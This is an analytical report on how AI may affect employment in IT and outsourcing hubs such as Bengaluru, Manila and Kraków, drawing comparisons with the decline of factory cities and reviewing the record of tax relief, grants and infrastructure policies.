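Exchange rates can make such moves more attractive. A euro was worth about 4.70 zlotys on average in 2022 and about 4.25 in 2025. A salary of 12,000 zlotys a month therefore cost a foreign employer about €2,550 in 2022 and €2,820 in 2025, an 11 percent increase with no raise for the worker. The rupee fell against the dollar over the same years, which made Indian staff cheaper for American clients.

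### India: stable headcount, fewer graduates

India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2026 additions equal about 1 percent of the companies' combined workforce of roughly 1.5 million. The increase over 2025 looks larger than it otherwise would because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before.

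The latest quarterly results offer a rough test of whether AI has changed the relationship between revenue and jobs. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives the headcount at TCS. Headcounts for its rivals come from *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (Prokerala, 2026). *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue growth adjusted for exchange-rate changes.

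| July to September 2026 | Staff at the end | Growth in staff | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

Staff numbers grew slightly faster than revenue at all three companies, so revenue per worker fell a little. That could mean AI has made little difference so far, or that prices have fallen about as fast as productivity has risen. But many graduates joined during the quarter and may not have been working for clients yet. Over the year to September, Infosys added only 551 people and HCLTech 3,699.

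Analysts disagree about whether headcount at IT services firms still grows in line with revenue. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that it largely does. Aditya Jhaver of Crisil Ratings argues that AI is breaking the link, and that mass recruitment probably won't return even if revenue growth reaches double digits again (Sangeetha G, 2026, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*). The latest quarter's figures fit Vasu's view better, but they can't disprove Jhaver's prediction because double-digit growth hasn't returned.

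Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports that TCS kept its profit margin at 24 percent and Infosys at 21 percent. If AI had greatly increased output and the companies had kept the benefit, their margins should have risen. Either the gains are still modest or most of them have gone to clients as lower prices and to staff as higher pay.

At least until recently, weak demand probably explained more of the slowdown than AI did. Revenue has grown by only low single digits since the financial year that began in April 2023, when AI could do far less programming than it can now. The companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. By October 2026, Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) was listing AI-led pressure on prices alongside economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension.

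AI's effect is easier to see in particular jobs. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says companies are laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they are hiring to replace them. The affected jobs are in manual testing, basic technical support and the maintenance of existing software. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialized engineering is growing by about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3 percent. A manual tester can't easily move into a cybersecurity job, so many people may be unable to find work even if the total number of jobs is stable.

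Graduate recruitment has fallen much further than headcount. TCS expects to hire 25,000 graduates in the year to March 2027, and Infosys 20,000. In the year to March 2022, an exceptional boom year, they hired roughly 100,000 and 85,000, about four times as many in total. Wipro had hired 1,000 graduates by October, although it hopes to match last year's 7,500 by March.

A company that hires fewer graduates can shrink without laying anyone off. About 13 percent of TCS's staff, nearly 80,000 people, leave voluntarily each year, and the company would shrink by that much in a year if it stopped replacing them. It also matters to the city whether the replacements are graduates, who add to the industry's workforce, or experienced engineers from companies like Infosys, who leave vacancies behind.

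Other counts show headcount rising, but the staffing firm Xpheno estimates that it has fallen by 3 percent at the major companies in 2026, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Xpheno counts IT and engineering staff, which may explain part of the difference. The companies' own filings are better evidence of their total headcount, but they include employees outside India.

Jobs in foreign companies' own offices aren't guaranteed to be safe either. The American software company Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India in March 2026, according to Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs*. That is about three-quarters as many people as the five big IT companies added in the following six months. Those laid off included a 52-year-old who had worked there for 14 years and a 25-year-old in her first job.

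The largest companies in India's IT industry are still growing, so "slow death" is too strong. The Economist's view that the industry is surviving while life gets harder for many graduates is closer to the evidence. Most of the roughly six million Indians in IT still have their jobs, but young people in Bengaluru and Hyderabad are much less likely to get an IT job than they were in 2022.

### Manila and Cebu

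The Philippines specializes in customer support, much of it by telephone. Most of the work is in Metro Manila, with Cebu a distant second. The industry association IBPAP reported 1.82 million jobs and $38 billion of revenue in 2024, up from 1.7 million and $35.5 billion in 2023. Both grew by about 7 percent, so revenue per worker barely changed in the second year after ChatGPT's release.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained the most. At that rate, the company would need 13 percent fewer agents to resolve the same number of problems.

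The study probably understates what AI could now do to these jobs. The tool, from 2020 and 2021, only helped agents answer customers, whereas newer systems can handle many conversations without an agent. The Philippines may also be more vulnerable than India, because call centres have fewer other kinds of work for people whose tasks AI takes over. But cheaper support may lead companies to offer it to customers who now have to search a website for help.

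### Kraków: redundancies with low unemployment

Polish employers must notify the labour office before making collective redundancies, so Kraków has better figures than most hubs. The notices record planned redundancies, so some of the people counted may keep their jobs. The table combines figures from XYZ with later ones from WP Finanse's *1608 osób zwolnionych w pół roku. Fala redukcji w polskim mieście* (2026) and Bankier.pl's *Zwolnienia uderzają w Kraków* (2026).

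| Period | Employers | People | Planned or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 10 | 1,877 | Planned |
| All of 2025 | 34 | 4,443 | Planned |
| January–March 2026 | 14 | 1,290 | Planned |
| January–June 2026 | 18 | 1,608 | Dismissed |
| July 2026 | 2 | Almost 1,100 | Planned |

The first quarter of 2026 was better than the same quarter of 2025, but in July two employers announced nearly as many redundancies as 14 employers had between January and March.

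In late October, Super Express' *Zwolnienia grupowe w Krakowie. Ponad 4 tysiące pracowników może stracić etaty* reported that more than 4,000 jobs were at risk, mainly in IT, finance and accounting. It doesn't specify the period this figure covers, and the figure is close to the total for 2025, so it may include cuts that had already happened. A month later, the newspaper's *Zwolnienia grupowe w Małopolsce. Ponad 2600 pracowników dostało wypowiedzenia* reported that more than 2,600 people in the whole region had received notice since January.

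Not all of these jobs are in offices. The first-quarter plans included 285 making electrical equipment for cars. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Kraków* (2026) reports that the city's industry shrank by 10.2 percent in October. Employment fell by 3.8 percent, probably compared with a year earlier. If so, Kraków has lost a larger share of its jobs than India's big IT companies have, but these figures don't separate business services from manufacturing.

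Unemployment in Kraków has risen by 24 percent, according to wGospodarce's *Wzrost bezrobocia o 24 proc.! Wielkie miasto w kryzysie*, but the rate is still below 3 percent. A rise from 2.2 to 2.7 percent, for example, would fit both figures. Most people who lose a job there therefore seem to find another, retire or leave the city.

Median pay is still rising. It passed 9,200 zlotys a month in February, more than 7 percent higher than a year before. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if companies cut their lowest-paid jobs. If a company has 50 employees earning 8,000 zlotys and 50 earning 14,000, the average is 11,000. If it then dismisses ten of the lower-paid employees, the average rises by 3 percent.

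The oil company Shell's centre in Kraków employed 5,000 people at its peak and 4,700 at the end of 2025. Its managing director attributes the decline to a combination of automation, Shell's worldwide reorganization and the slower growth of a 20-year-old office. He says the centre now offers fewer entry-level jobs to graduates and fills many vacancies from within. He also denies any plan to move the centre to India, and it has extended a lease on 23,000 square metres of offices.

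Other companies have moved work to cheaper places. A manager quoted in Grafton Recruitment's *Business services 2026* (2026) says that Polish labour costs are approaching those of Spain and Portugal, and that companies are reconsidering which tasks to do in cheaper locations. Payments, data entry and basic technical support are the most likely to move. AI can do much of the same work, so a company may move a job to India this year and automate it there a few years later.

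Nationally, employers planned more than 28,000 redundancies between January and July 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Mniej zwolnień grupowych. Ale są pierwsze redukcje z powodu wdrażania AI* (2026). In the same months of 2025 they planned somewhat more than 32,000, not counting 52,000 notices that the post office gave its staff to change their terms of employment. The newspaper's 2025 figure includes those notices, so it shows a fall of more than two-thirds. The newspaper also reports the first redundancies that employers attribute to AI.

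Polish business services as a whole grew by 6.2 percent to 488,700 jobs in the year to early 2025. But by the end of 2025, demand for the types of staff that Grafton Recruitment tracks, measured by job advertisements, was between 12 and 44 percent below its level in early 2023. Grafton's report describes the market as stable, though a recruitment company has a reason to say so. The drop in advertisements may partly reflect fewer people changing jobs, but it still leaves fewer openings for graduates and people who have been laid off.

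### Why maps of exposure don't predict job losses

Several organizations have mapped which regions AI could affect most. On the OECD's map, the share of workers whose jobs are highly exposed to generative AI ranges across regions from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Regions with a lot of IT, finance and education rank high.

Barreto and colleagues explain that the OECD counts workers as highly exposed if AI could do or speed up more than half of the tasks in their occupation. A payroll clerk with 49 percent of tasks exposed is therefore not counted. The estimates are based on ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, so they are too low for present systems. But they also include teachers who spend less time preparing lessons and are in no danger of losing their jobs.

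High exposure to automation has been a poor guide to job losses before. In 2016 the International Labour Organization judged that 89 percent of workers in Philippine outsourcing had jobs at high risk of automation. The industry employed about 1.15 million people that year and nearly 60 percent more by 2024.

Evidence from rich countries is consistent with this. Barreto and colleagues measured regions' exposure to digital technologies such as software and robots in the 2010s. More exposed regions went on to gain jobs overall, mostly in business services and non-routine work, and lost jobs only where the exposed industries relied on routine manual work. AI may have a different effect because it can do some of the non-routine office work that grew in those years.

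*Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, from Tufts University's Fletcher School, estimates job losses directly. It puts them at 18 percent in the information industry, 16 percent in both finance and professional services, and 55 percent among computer programmers. University towns such as Ann Arbor and Boulder are among its 25 most vulnerable metropolitan areas, although old universities were associated with recovery in factory cities.

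The estimate of 9.3 million lost jobs depends on two assumptions. Digital Planet assumes that AI already does 25 percent of the work in the most automated tasks, and it sets the shares for other tasks by how often people use chatbots for them. It also assumes that every task then moves the same distance along an S-shaped curve. A task that starts at 1 percent automated ends at 60 percent, one that starts at 10 percent ends at 94 percent, and one that starts at 25 percent ends at 98 percent.

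The researchers state that this distance has no set conversion into years, so the two to five years in their headline is a judgement rather than a result of the calculation. The choice of distance greatly affects the projections. In 33 occupations with 4.9 million workers, the projected loss ranges from under 10 percent to over 40 percent depending on how fast companies adopt AI.

The index estimates job losses from automated tasks using the past relationship between changes in an occupation's tasks and changes in its employment. On average, each extra percentage point of automation eliminates 0.75 percent of the jobs. That relationship comes from decades in which technology changed more slowly, and the index leaves out new jobs. It is useful for ranking American cities by risk, but planning for 9.3 million lost jobs would be a mistake. It also does not cover Bengaluru or Manila, whose clients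 could cut their orders whether or not local companies adopt AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely discussed evidence on beginners is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used payroll records for millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

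The 13 percent figure compares jobs within the same company, which removes the effect of a bad year that affects all jobs equally. But a company in trouble often stops hiring beginners before it cuts back elsewhere, and software companies had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. So some of the fall might have happened without AI.

Other research supports the finding about hiring more than it supports a wider loss of jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied 285,000 American companies and found that those that adopted generative AI then employed fewer junior workers, mainly because they slowed hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on the pay or hours of exposed workers in Denmark. Hampole and colleagues (2025), whose study Barreto and colleagues summarize, found that adopting AI was associated with employment growth in highly exposed occupations.

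These studies compare occupations or companies, not cities, and Barreto and colleagues note that evidence on local labour markets is only starting to emerge. The effects could be larger in an IT services hub than in a typical American or Danish city, because beginners make up a large share of its workforce and the work comes from abroad.

An IT hub could shrink considerably without any layoffs if companies hired too few beginners. Suppose a city has a million IT workers and 5 percent of them retire, move away or leave the industry each year. It needs 50,000 beginners a year to keep its workforce level. If companies hired only 25,000 a year, the city would have about 200,000 fewer IT workers after ten years.

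## Where the comparison with factory cities holds and where it fails

Two well-known warnings about AI and cities rest on the comparison with the Rust Belt. In *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argued that cities risk underestimating AI, just as manufacturing towns failed to recognize the threat from new technology. One reason he gives, quoted in *The handwriting's on the wall, reinvent or be destroyed by AI* (2025), is that office jobs pay more than assembly-line jobs and so keep more restaurants, shops and transit in business. American estimates support him, since they show that a high-tech job creates more additional local jobs than the average tradable job does.

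Frey doesn't regard decline as inevitable. He contrasts Detroit, which spent heavily on its carmakers, with Boston, which moved from shipping to factories and then to technology and finance, drawing on young talent each time. He slightly oversimplifies when he faults Pittsburgh as well as Detroit for failing to develop new industries, since Pennsylvania was funding a technology centre in Pittsburgh by 1983.

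Boston is also one of the cities that worry Bhaskar Chakravorti, who chairs Digital Planet and calls such places "wired belts". Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, quotes his estimate that 14 American metropolitan areas built on knowledge work face 3.6 times the job loss and more than five times the income loss of areas with more traditional work.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, accepts the parallel between AI and Chinese imports but considers it good news. He argues that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive, and that their output grew by 50 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2024. Slok may be right about the national economy, but American factory employment fell by more than a fifth over the same years, and a town that lost its factory gained little from higher output elsewhere.

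### Why graduates helped

Factory cities with more graduates grew faster after the factories declined. This may be because graduates adapt better to any shock, since they learn new work quickly and start more companies. Or it may be because they had the qualifications that banks, hospitals and software firms wanted while those employers were growing. Adaptability should still help a city whose main industry AI disrupts, but qualifications may help much less if AI can do the work they lead to.

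The timing of the effect fits both explanations. Gagliardi and colleagues found the benefit only once factories began to decline, when demand for graduates was rising. Adaptability would also have been of little use earlier, because most cities had less to adapt to.

In *Cities, Skills, and Regional Change*, Glaeser, Ponzetto and Tobio (2011) looked much further back, at almost 200 years of regional change in the United States. Education explains fairly well which cities were resilient in recent decades, but it doesn't seem to predict which counties grew a century ago. Industries also declined then, but few employers wanted large numbers of graduates, so this result favours the explanation based on demand. This evidence is loose because a county's growth isn't the same as its recovery from a shock. Gagliardi and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Glaeser and Saiz that found skilled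 cities more resilient over the last century.

Other results from Glaeser and colleagues suggest that skilled residents help a place adapt. In their model, educated people start more businesses, whose new products create demand for workers. In their data, places with more skilled residents had faster growth in productivity or entrepreneurship, at least outside the American West. A laid-off programmer in Bengaluru could also start a business, and AI makes it cheaper to start a software company, but it also reduces the number of employees the company needs.

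In the OECD's study of 449 labour markets, Barreto and colleagues found that more than half of the places either held up or recovered within ten years, although three-quarters lost employment or productivity at some point. Places with more higher education, a broader service sector and younger residents did better. The importance of a broad service sector suggests that graduates need other employers to move to.

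There are early signs of trouble in Beijing, a technology hub in a middle-income country. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) compares neighbourhoods by how exposed their jobs were in 2018. After the release of ChatGPT, the most exposed neighbourhoods gained skilled workers, but wages there stagnated. The researchers associate this with overcrowding in the job market and with work that requires less skill. But China had tightened its rules on internet companies shortly before ChatGPT's release, and many of those companies are probably in the same neighbourhoods.

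Demand for graduates probably explains more of the factory cities' recovery than adaptability does. If so, having many graduates will help an IT-services hub mainly when other work for graduates is growing there, as medicine and research grew in Pittsburgh.

### Digital technology created jobs in the 2010s

The same OECD chapter has the best evidence against the pessimists. Barreto and colleagues counted patent applications from 2012 to 2021 in 40 digital technologies, such as software and robots, and matched them to industries by comparing the patents' wording with industry descriptions. They then used the shift-share formula to calculate each region's exposure from its mix of industries in 2010. Their comparison controls for employment growth before 2012.

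Regions more exposed to digital innovation gained jobs between 2012 and 2017. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with 4 extra jobs for every 1,000 people of working age in the United States, in Germany and across a group of 12 European countries, and with 20 in Canada.

The gains were mostly in non-routine work and in services such as IT, finance and law. Regions lost jobs where the technology mainly suited routine manual work, such as making machinery. Small and medium-sized firms made most of these cuts, and many of those workers stayed out of work. Germany was the exception, possibly because its vocational training and tradition of negotiation between employers and workers helped people move to other jobs in the same company.

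Digital tools saved labour in the 2010s, but as prices fell, customers usually ordered enough extra work to more than make up for it. If AI works the same way, Bengaluru and Kraków should gain jobs.

That is a weaker reason for optimism than it seems. The employment records end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the main result only covers the period up to 2017. In the 2010s, digital technology needed people to write and maintain software, and many of them worked in the hubs. AI can now write much of that software. Non-routine office work was the safest kind in the OECD's data, but it includes much of what AI does best. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't capture recent AI, which may matter most in regions that specialize in IT and finance.

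Another weakness of the method is that patents filed in 2020 can't have created jobs in 2017. The index therefore partly measures which industries were becoming more digital, and those industries may have been growing for other reasons.

Findings on AI specifically are mixed. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds higher wages in regions more exposed to AI, whereas exposure to older kinds of automation displaced workers. It also cites Huang (2024), who found that the share of people in work fell more in American commuting areas with higher AI exposure between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. These findings could both be true, because average pay rises when the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs.

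### How fast the jobs could go

Some factory cities lost their jobs very quickly. The table compares three of them with Digital Planet's projection for San Jose, which The Fletcher School lists as the American region with the largest share of jobs at risk. Detroit declined over several decades, which Angelo contrasts with the view of Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within 18 months.

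| Place | Period | Share of all jobs lost | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łódź | 1990–92 | 28% | 15% |
| Pittsburgh area | 1980–83 | 8.5% | About 3% |
| City of Detroit | 1970–90 | 44% | 3% |
| San Jose area (projected) | Two to five years | 9.9% | 2–5% |

Even without counting new jobs, San Jose would lose jobs about as fast as Pittsburgh did and much more slowly than Łódź did. If Suleyman is right about entry-level jobs, the losses could come much faster.

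AI can spread faster than factory machinery did. A steel company had to order new equipment and build a plant around it, and it often kept old mills running because it had already paid for them. A bank can give an AI tool to all its offices within a week, but it still has to check the results, satisfy its regulators and wait for outsourcing contracts to expire, which may take years.

In Poland the change has so far looked more like stagnation than collapse. XYZ.pl reports that IT exports were 2.1 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2025 and had been flat for more than a year, while exports of business services had fallen slightly to 3.5 percent. A stronger zloty may explain some of this.

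The pace of job losses matters because replacement jobs arrive slowly. Pittsburgh took about ten years to regain its earlier number of jobs, and the large service centres came to Łódź more than 15 years after its mills failed. If 5 percent of a hub's IT workers retire or leave the industry each year, the workforce can shrink by 3 percent a year without dismissals, but if it shrinks by 15 percent a year, employers have to dismiss about a tenth of their staff annually.

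### Workers who can leave

Many people expect office workers to cope better than steelworkers did, and some good evidence supports this. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored American occupations on four things that help people after they lose a job: savings, youth, living in a densely populated area, and skills that other employers want. Age makes a large difference. After the 2007–09 recession, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

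Of the 37.1 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt. These workers include software developers, lawyers and financial managers, and they are most concentrated in technology hubs such as San Jose and Seattle. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and a low capacity to adapt. Most of these are clerks, receptionists and secretaries, and 86 percent are women.

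The hubs outside America have workers of both kinds. A software engineer in Bengaluru is much like one in Seattle, but with smaller savings. A payroll clerk in Kraków or a call-centre agent in Manila may be more like the 6.1 million, though usually younger. The claim that educated workers retrain easily therefore fits Bengaluru better than Manila.

It may not hold even in Bengaluru. The scores depend partly on official forecasts of which occupations will grow by 2034, and AI could make those forecasts wrong. Most of the evidence behind the scores also comes from local job losses, after which people could look for similar work elsewhere. Manning and colleagues concede that if AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than any characteristic of the worker. A Pittsburgh steelworker in 1983 could look for construction work in a growing southern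 city, but a programmer who leaves Kraków may find that employers in Warsaw have bought the same AI tools.

In most rich countries, fewer than 3 percent of people move between regions in a year. IT workers probably move more, since many have already moved once for work, rent their homes and have no children at local schools. Moving would help them and keep local unemployment low, but the city would lose the young graduates it needs to attract new employers, and the children they would have raised there.

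A hub could start losing people because fewer move there, even if no more leave. Barreto and colleagues note that in American areas exposed to Chinese imports, migration reduced the number of factory workers because fewer people arrived, not because more left. If 60,000 people a year move to a city and 40,000 leave, it gains 20,000. If arrivals halve and departures stay the same, it loses 10,000 a year.

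### Offices are easier to reuse than mills

An empty office block is generally easier to reuse than an old factory because it has no heavy plant to demolish and usually no contaminated soil to remove. Another company can often move in within months. By contrast, the Manufaktura centre in Łódź opened ten years after the plans were ready, and Detroit's main railway station stood empty for about 30 years.

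Offices are harder to turn into homes because modern office floors are often so deep that the middle gets no daylight, and each flat needs its own plumbing. Knowledge at Wharton's *Cities Can’t Afford to Fight the Last War* argues that cities aren't being honest about what these conversions cost, and that AI will put more pressure on office districts. Many of Bengaluru's offices are also in large business parks far from the centre, where conversion makes less sense than it did in central Manchester.

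The condition of the buildings mattered less to recovery than the demand for them. Łódź reused many of its mills well and still lost a quarter of its people. Manchester filled its centre because students and office workers wanted to live there. If AI reduces the number of office workers in Kraków, it reduces the demand for flats as well as for offices. Having buildings that are easy to reuse is an advantage for an IT hub, but probably a small one.

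### Where the work goes

When factory work left a city, another city often gained it. Workers in Bangladesh replaced textile workers in Łódź, and workers in Polish car plants replaced Italians, according to XYZ.pl. Office work moved in a similar way. American companies replaced their typists and bookkeepers partly with software and partly with workers abroad, according to Vital City's *Avoiding the Jetsons Fallacy*. Manila, Bengaluru and Kraków grew by taking on this kind of work, but if AI takes it over, no other city gains the jobs.

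Whether work moves to another country or to software makes little difference to someone who loses a job, since a weaver in Łódź gained nothing from the new jobs in Bangladesh. It matters more to a city that wants the work back. A city can become cheaper than its rivals if wages or the currency fall, but it will struggle to stay cheaper than software whose price keeps falling. The shift to software could also hurt poorer cities that hoped to follow Bengaluru. Łódź rebuilt part of its economy by taking office work from richer countries, and there may be less of that work for the next city.

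Jobs have disappeared before without moving elsewhere, and the local effects varied. Barreto and colleagues summarize two studies of industrial robots. In the United States, areas more exposed to robots between 1990 and 2007 lost jobs and pay and gained few service jobs. In Germany, robots also reduced factory employment, but new service jobs offset the losses, which fell mostly on people entering the labour market.

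New jobs in AI are concentrated in a few places. New York and San Francisco have 65 percent of America's AI engineers, according to a report cited in Vital City's *Everyone Got Cities Wrong*. Some of Chakravorti's "wired belts" may therefore gain AI jobs as they lose existing ones. Manila is in a worse position because it could lose call-centre work without attracting many AI companies.

### The old factory regions

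AI also changes which places are at risk. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* estimated that 43 percent of workers in San Jose could see AI affect at least half their tasks, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. Toledo, a former manufacturing hub that failed to recover, is also among the less exposed cities.

*AI and American Dynamism* (Orrell, 2025) offers two readings of this pattern. Regions that have already lost their factory jobs may escape the next round of disruption, because AI can't yet do much physical work. Or they may fall further behind, because people in the big cities will learn to use AI from each other and new companies will start near them. Brookings similarly expects the less exposed regions to miss the largest gains.

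Average exposure to AI differs fairly little between highly urban American counties, at 35 percent, and rural ones, at 30 percent. Factory work was much more concentrated, so a national loss of factory jobs could ruin one city and hardly affect another. The effects of AI may be spread more evenly within the United States, but Kraków's exposure is more concentrated because the city depends so heavily on business services.

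An industrial past doesn't protect a city that recovered by attracting office work. Łódź and Manchester are probably more exposed to AI than they would have been if their recoveries had failed. Pittsburgh may be safer because it relies so much on hospitals. Digital Planet projects that AI will eliminate 3.6 percent of American jobs in health care and social assistance, compared with 15.6 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

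### Bengaluru starts from growth

Pittsburgh and Detroit declined in a rich country whose population was growing slowly. Bengaluru is still expanding rapidly, in a much poorer country where many people want to leave farming. Its other industries could grow enough to hide a large loss of IT jobs.

Suppose Bengaluru has 5.6 million jobs, 1.2 million of them in IT, and loses 30 percent of the IT jobs, or 360,000, over ten years. With a local multiplier of 0.5, another 180,000 jobs disappear, for a total loss of 540,000. If the 4.4 million jobs outside IT would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, they would have added about 960,000. The city would then end the decade with about 420,000 more jobs, an increase of about 8 percent. But with the multiplier of 2.6 that Karnataka's government claims, the total loss would be about 1.3 million, and employment would fall by about 6 percent.

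Low wages protect Indian workers from AI less than one might expect. A foreign client will compare the price of AI with the $45,000 it might pay for a programmer's time, not with the programmer's $5,000 salary. The outsourcing company could cut its price and still pay the programmer, but it would have less to spend on managers, offices and training, which also support jobs in the city.

India's weaker social insurance would make a loss of IT jobs more painful. When Pittsburgh's mills closed, pensions and unemployment benefits kept money coming into local shops, and Medicare and union health plans helped pay for the hospital jobs that followed. Most workers in India have no unemployment insurance, and Bengaluru's IT workers are mostly too young to draw a pension. Spending would probably fall faster after layoffs in Bengaluru than it did in Pittsburgh, and the drivers, cooks and cleaners who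 depend on that spending have the least savings.

They might also leave sooner. Notowidigdo found that public benefits explain much of why Americans without degrees stay in declining cities. A cook who moved to Bengaluru from a village has little reason to keep paying the city's rents after losing the job. Unemployment in Bengaluru could stay low even after a severe loss of jobs, because many of the unemployed would be back in their villages.

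## Policies to bring new employers: their record and their fit

A hub that loses office work to AI will need other employers that bring in money from outside. Governments have tried to attract such employers with tax relief, grants, roads, universities and government offices. Economists have evaluated most of these policies, but mainly in rich countries and in places that had lost factories or never had many.

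### Tax relief and grants

In 1994 the US government designated poor districts in six cities, including Detroit, as Empowerment Zones and offered them tax breaks and grants. Employers could claim a tax credit of up to 20 percent of the first $15,000 in annual wages they paid to each person who lived and worked in the zone. Each zone could also draw on $100 million for purposes such as training, business advice and repairs.

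*Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy* (Busso, Gregory and Kline, 2013) compares these zones with districts whose applications had failed or succeeded only later. Those districts are a fairer comparison than the average American district, because governments pick places that are already in trouble. Employment grew by 12 to 21 percent more in the zones, and weekly pay rose by 8 to 13 percent for residents who worked there. Rents hardly changed, so landlords didn't absorb the gain.

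The estimates are imprecise because there were only six zones. The economists' main estimate of the extra earnings is $296 million a year, but their pessimistic one is $36 million. The zones were also small. Detroit's held about a tenth of the city's residents, and the city as a whole kept losing jobs.

Opportunity Zones, a much larger American programme, have done less for the people who live in them. Since 2018, investors who put their capital gains into designated poor neighbourhoods have been able to postpone or avoid tax, at a cost of about $8.2 billion between 2020 and 2024. *Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones* (Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark, 2025) found that jobs in the zones rose by 1.3 percent, but losses in nearby poor areas cancelled about 83 percent of the gain. Fewer than one in eight of the new jobs went to people living in any of the zones. The tax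 break rewards investment instead of hiring, and a developer can claim it on a building that would have gone up anyway.

Britain had better results from grants that paid part of the cost of investment in poor areas. European rules capped the subsidy in each area, and the caps changed over time for reasons unrelated to local firms. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) used those changes to estimate that raising the cap by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money and did nothing extra. A 2012 version of the study put the cost at only about $6,300 per job and found no sign that the jobs had moved from neighbouring areas.

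The grants' conditions may explain why. According to What Works Growth, firms had to pay 65 percent of a project's cost and sell mainly to national or international markets. A subsidized exporter mostly takes customers from firms elsewhere, rather than from nearby competitors as a subsidized hairdresser would.

Software and business-services companies would easily meet the second condition. But a few very large employers dominate most hubs, and large companies responded least to the British grants. Relief from profit tax, which Poland used to attract factories to Łódź, has another weakness now, because a company gets it whether people or software do the work. A wage credit at least favours employing people, but it would matter little for a task that AI can do at a tenth of the cost.

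California's main tax credit for employers suggests a better design. Companies receive it for hiring, officials choose which companies get it, and those that miss their targets have to repay the money. Freedman and colleagues think these features have helped it create jobs. Such a credit also needs officials who can tell a good project from a bad one and will stand up to a large employer that breaks its promises.

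### What one extra job costs

Governments usually announce the subsidy divided by the number of jobs promised. That figure leaves out two things, the jobs that would have come anyway and the jobs that merely moved from nearby:

cost per extra job = subsidy per job ÷ (share that would not have come otherwise × share not moved from nearby)

Suppose Karnataka pays an employer $5,000, about a year's starting salary for a programmer, for each of 1,000 jobs. In a 1999 survey that Busso and colleagues cite, a third of the firms using the Empowerment Zone credit called it very or extremely important to their hiring. If a third of the 1,000 jobs similarly depend on the subsidy, it brings 333 jobs. If 83 percent of those come at the expense of nearby areas, as in the Opportunity Zones, 57 are left. The state has spent $5 million, or about $88,000 for each extra job.

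| Share of jobs that moved from nearby | A third would not have come otherwise | A tenth would not have come otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Half | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| 83% | $88,000 | $294,000 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a whole city, because an Opportunity Zone is a neighbourhood of a few thousand people and a firm can qualify by moving a few streets. The left-hand column may be too optimistic, because firms have a reason to exaggerate how much a subsidy influenced them. Timothy Bartik, one of the economists behind the lower estimates of the local multiplier, concluded in a 2018 review that a typical American incentive determines between 2 and 25 percent of the location choices it pays for. Counting other local jobs, with a multiplier of 0.5, reduces the $88,000 to $59,000.

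How long the jobs last matters at least as much. If an extra job costs the state $15,000, it pays $1,000 per year of work if the job lasts 15 years, but $5,000 per year if AI takes over the work after three.

### Dams, roads and European funds

The Tennessee Valley Authority is the strongest case for infrastructure. From 1933 this federal corporation built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal in one of the poorest parts of the United States, and sold the electricity cheaply within the region. At its peak in the early 1950s the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, or 10 percent of its income.

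Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the Tennessee Valley with areas where Congress considered similar authorities but never approved them. Both farm and factory employment grew faster in the Valley until 1960. When the subsidies ended, the gain in farm jobs disappeared, but factory jobs kept growing faster than elsewhere for another 40 years. Kline and Moretti estimate long-run benefits of $23.8 billion to the country, against costs of $17.3 billion.

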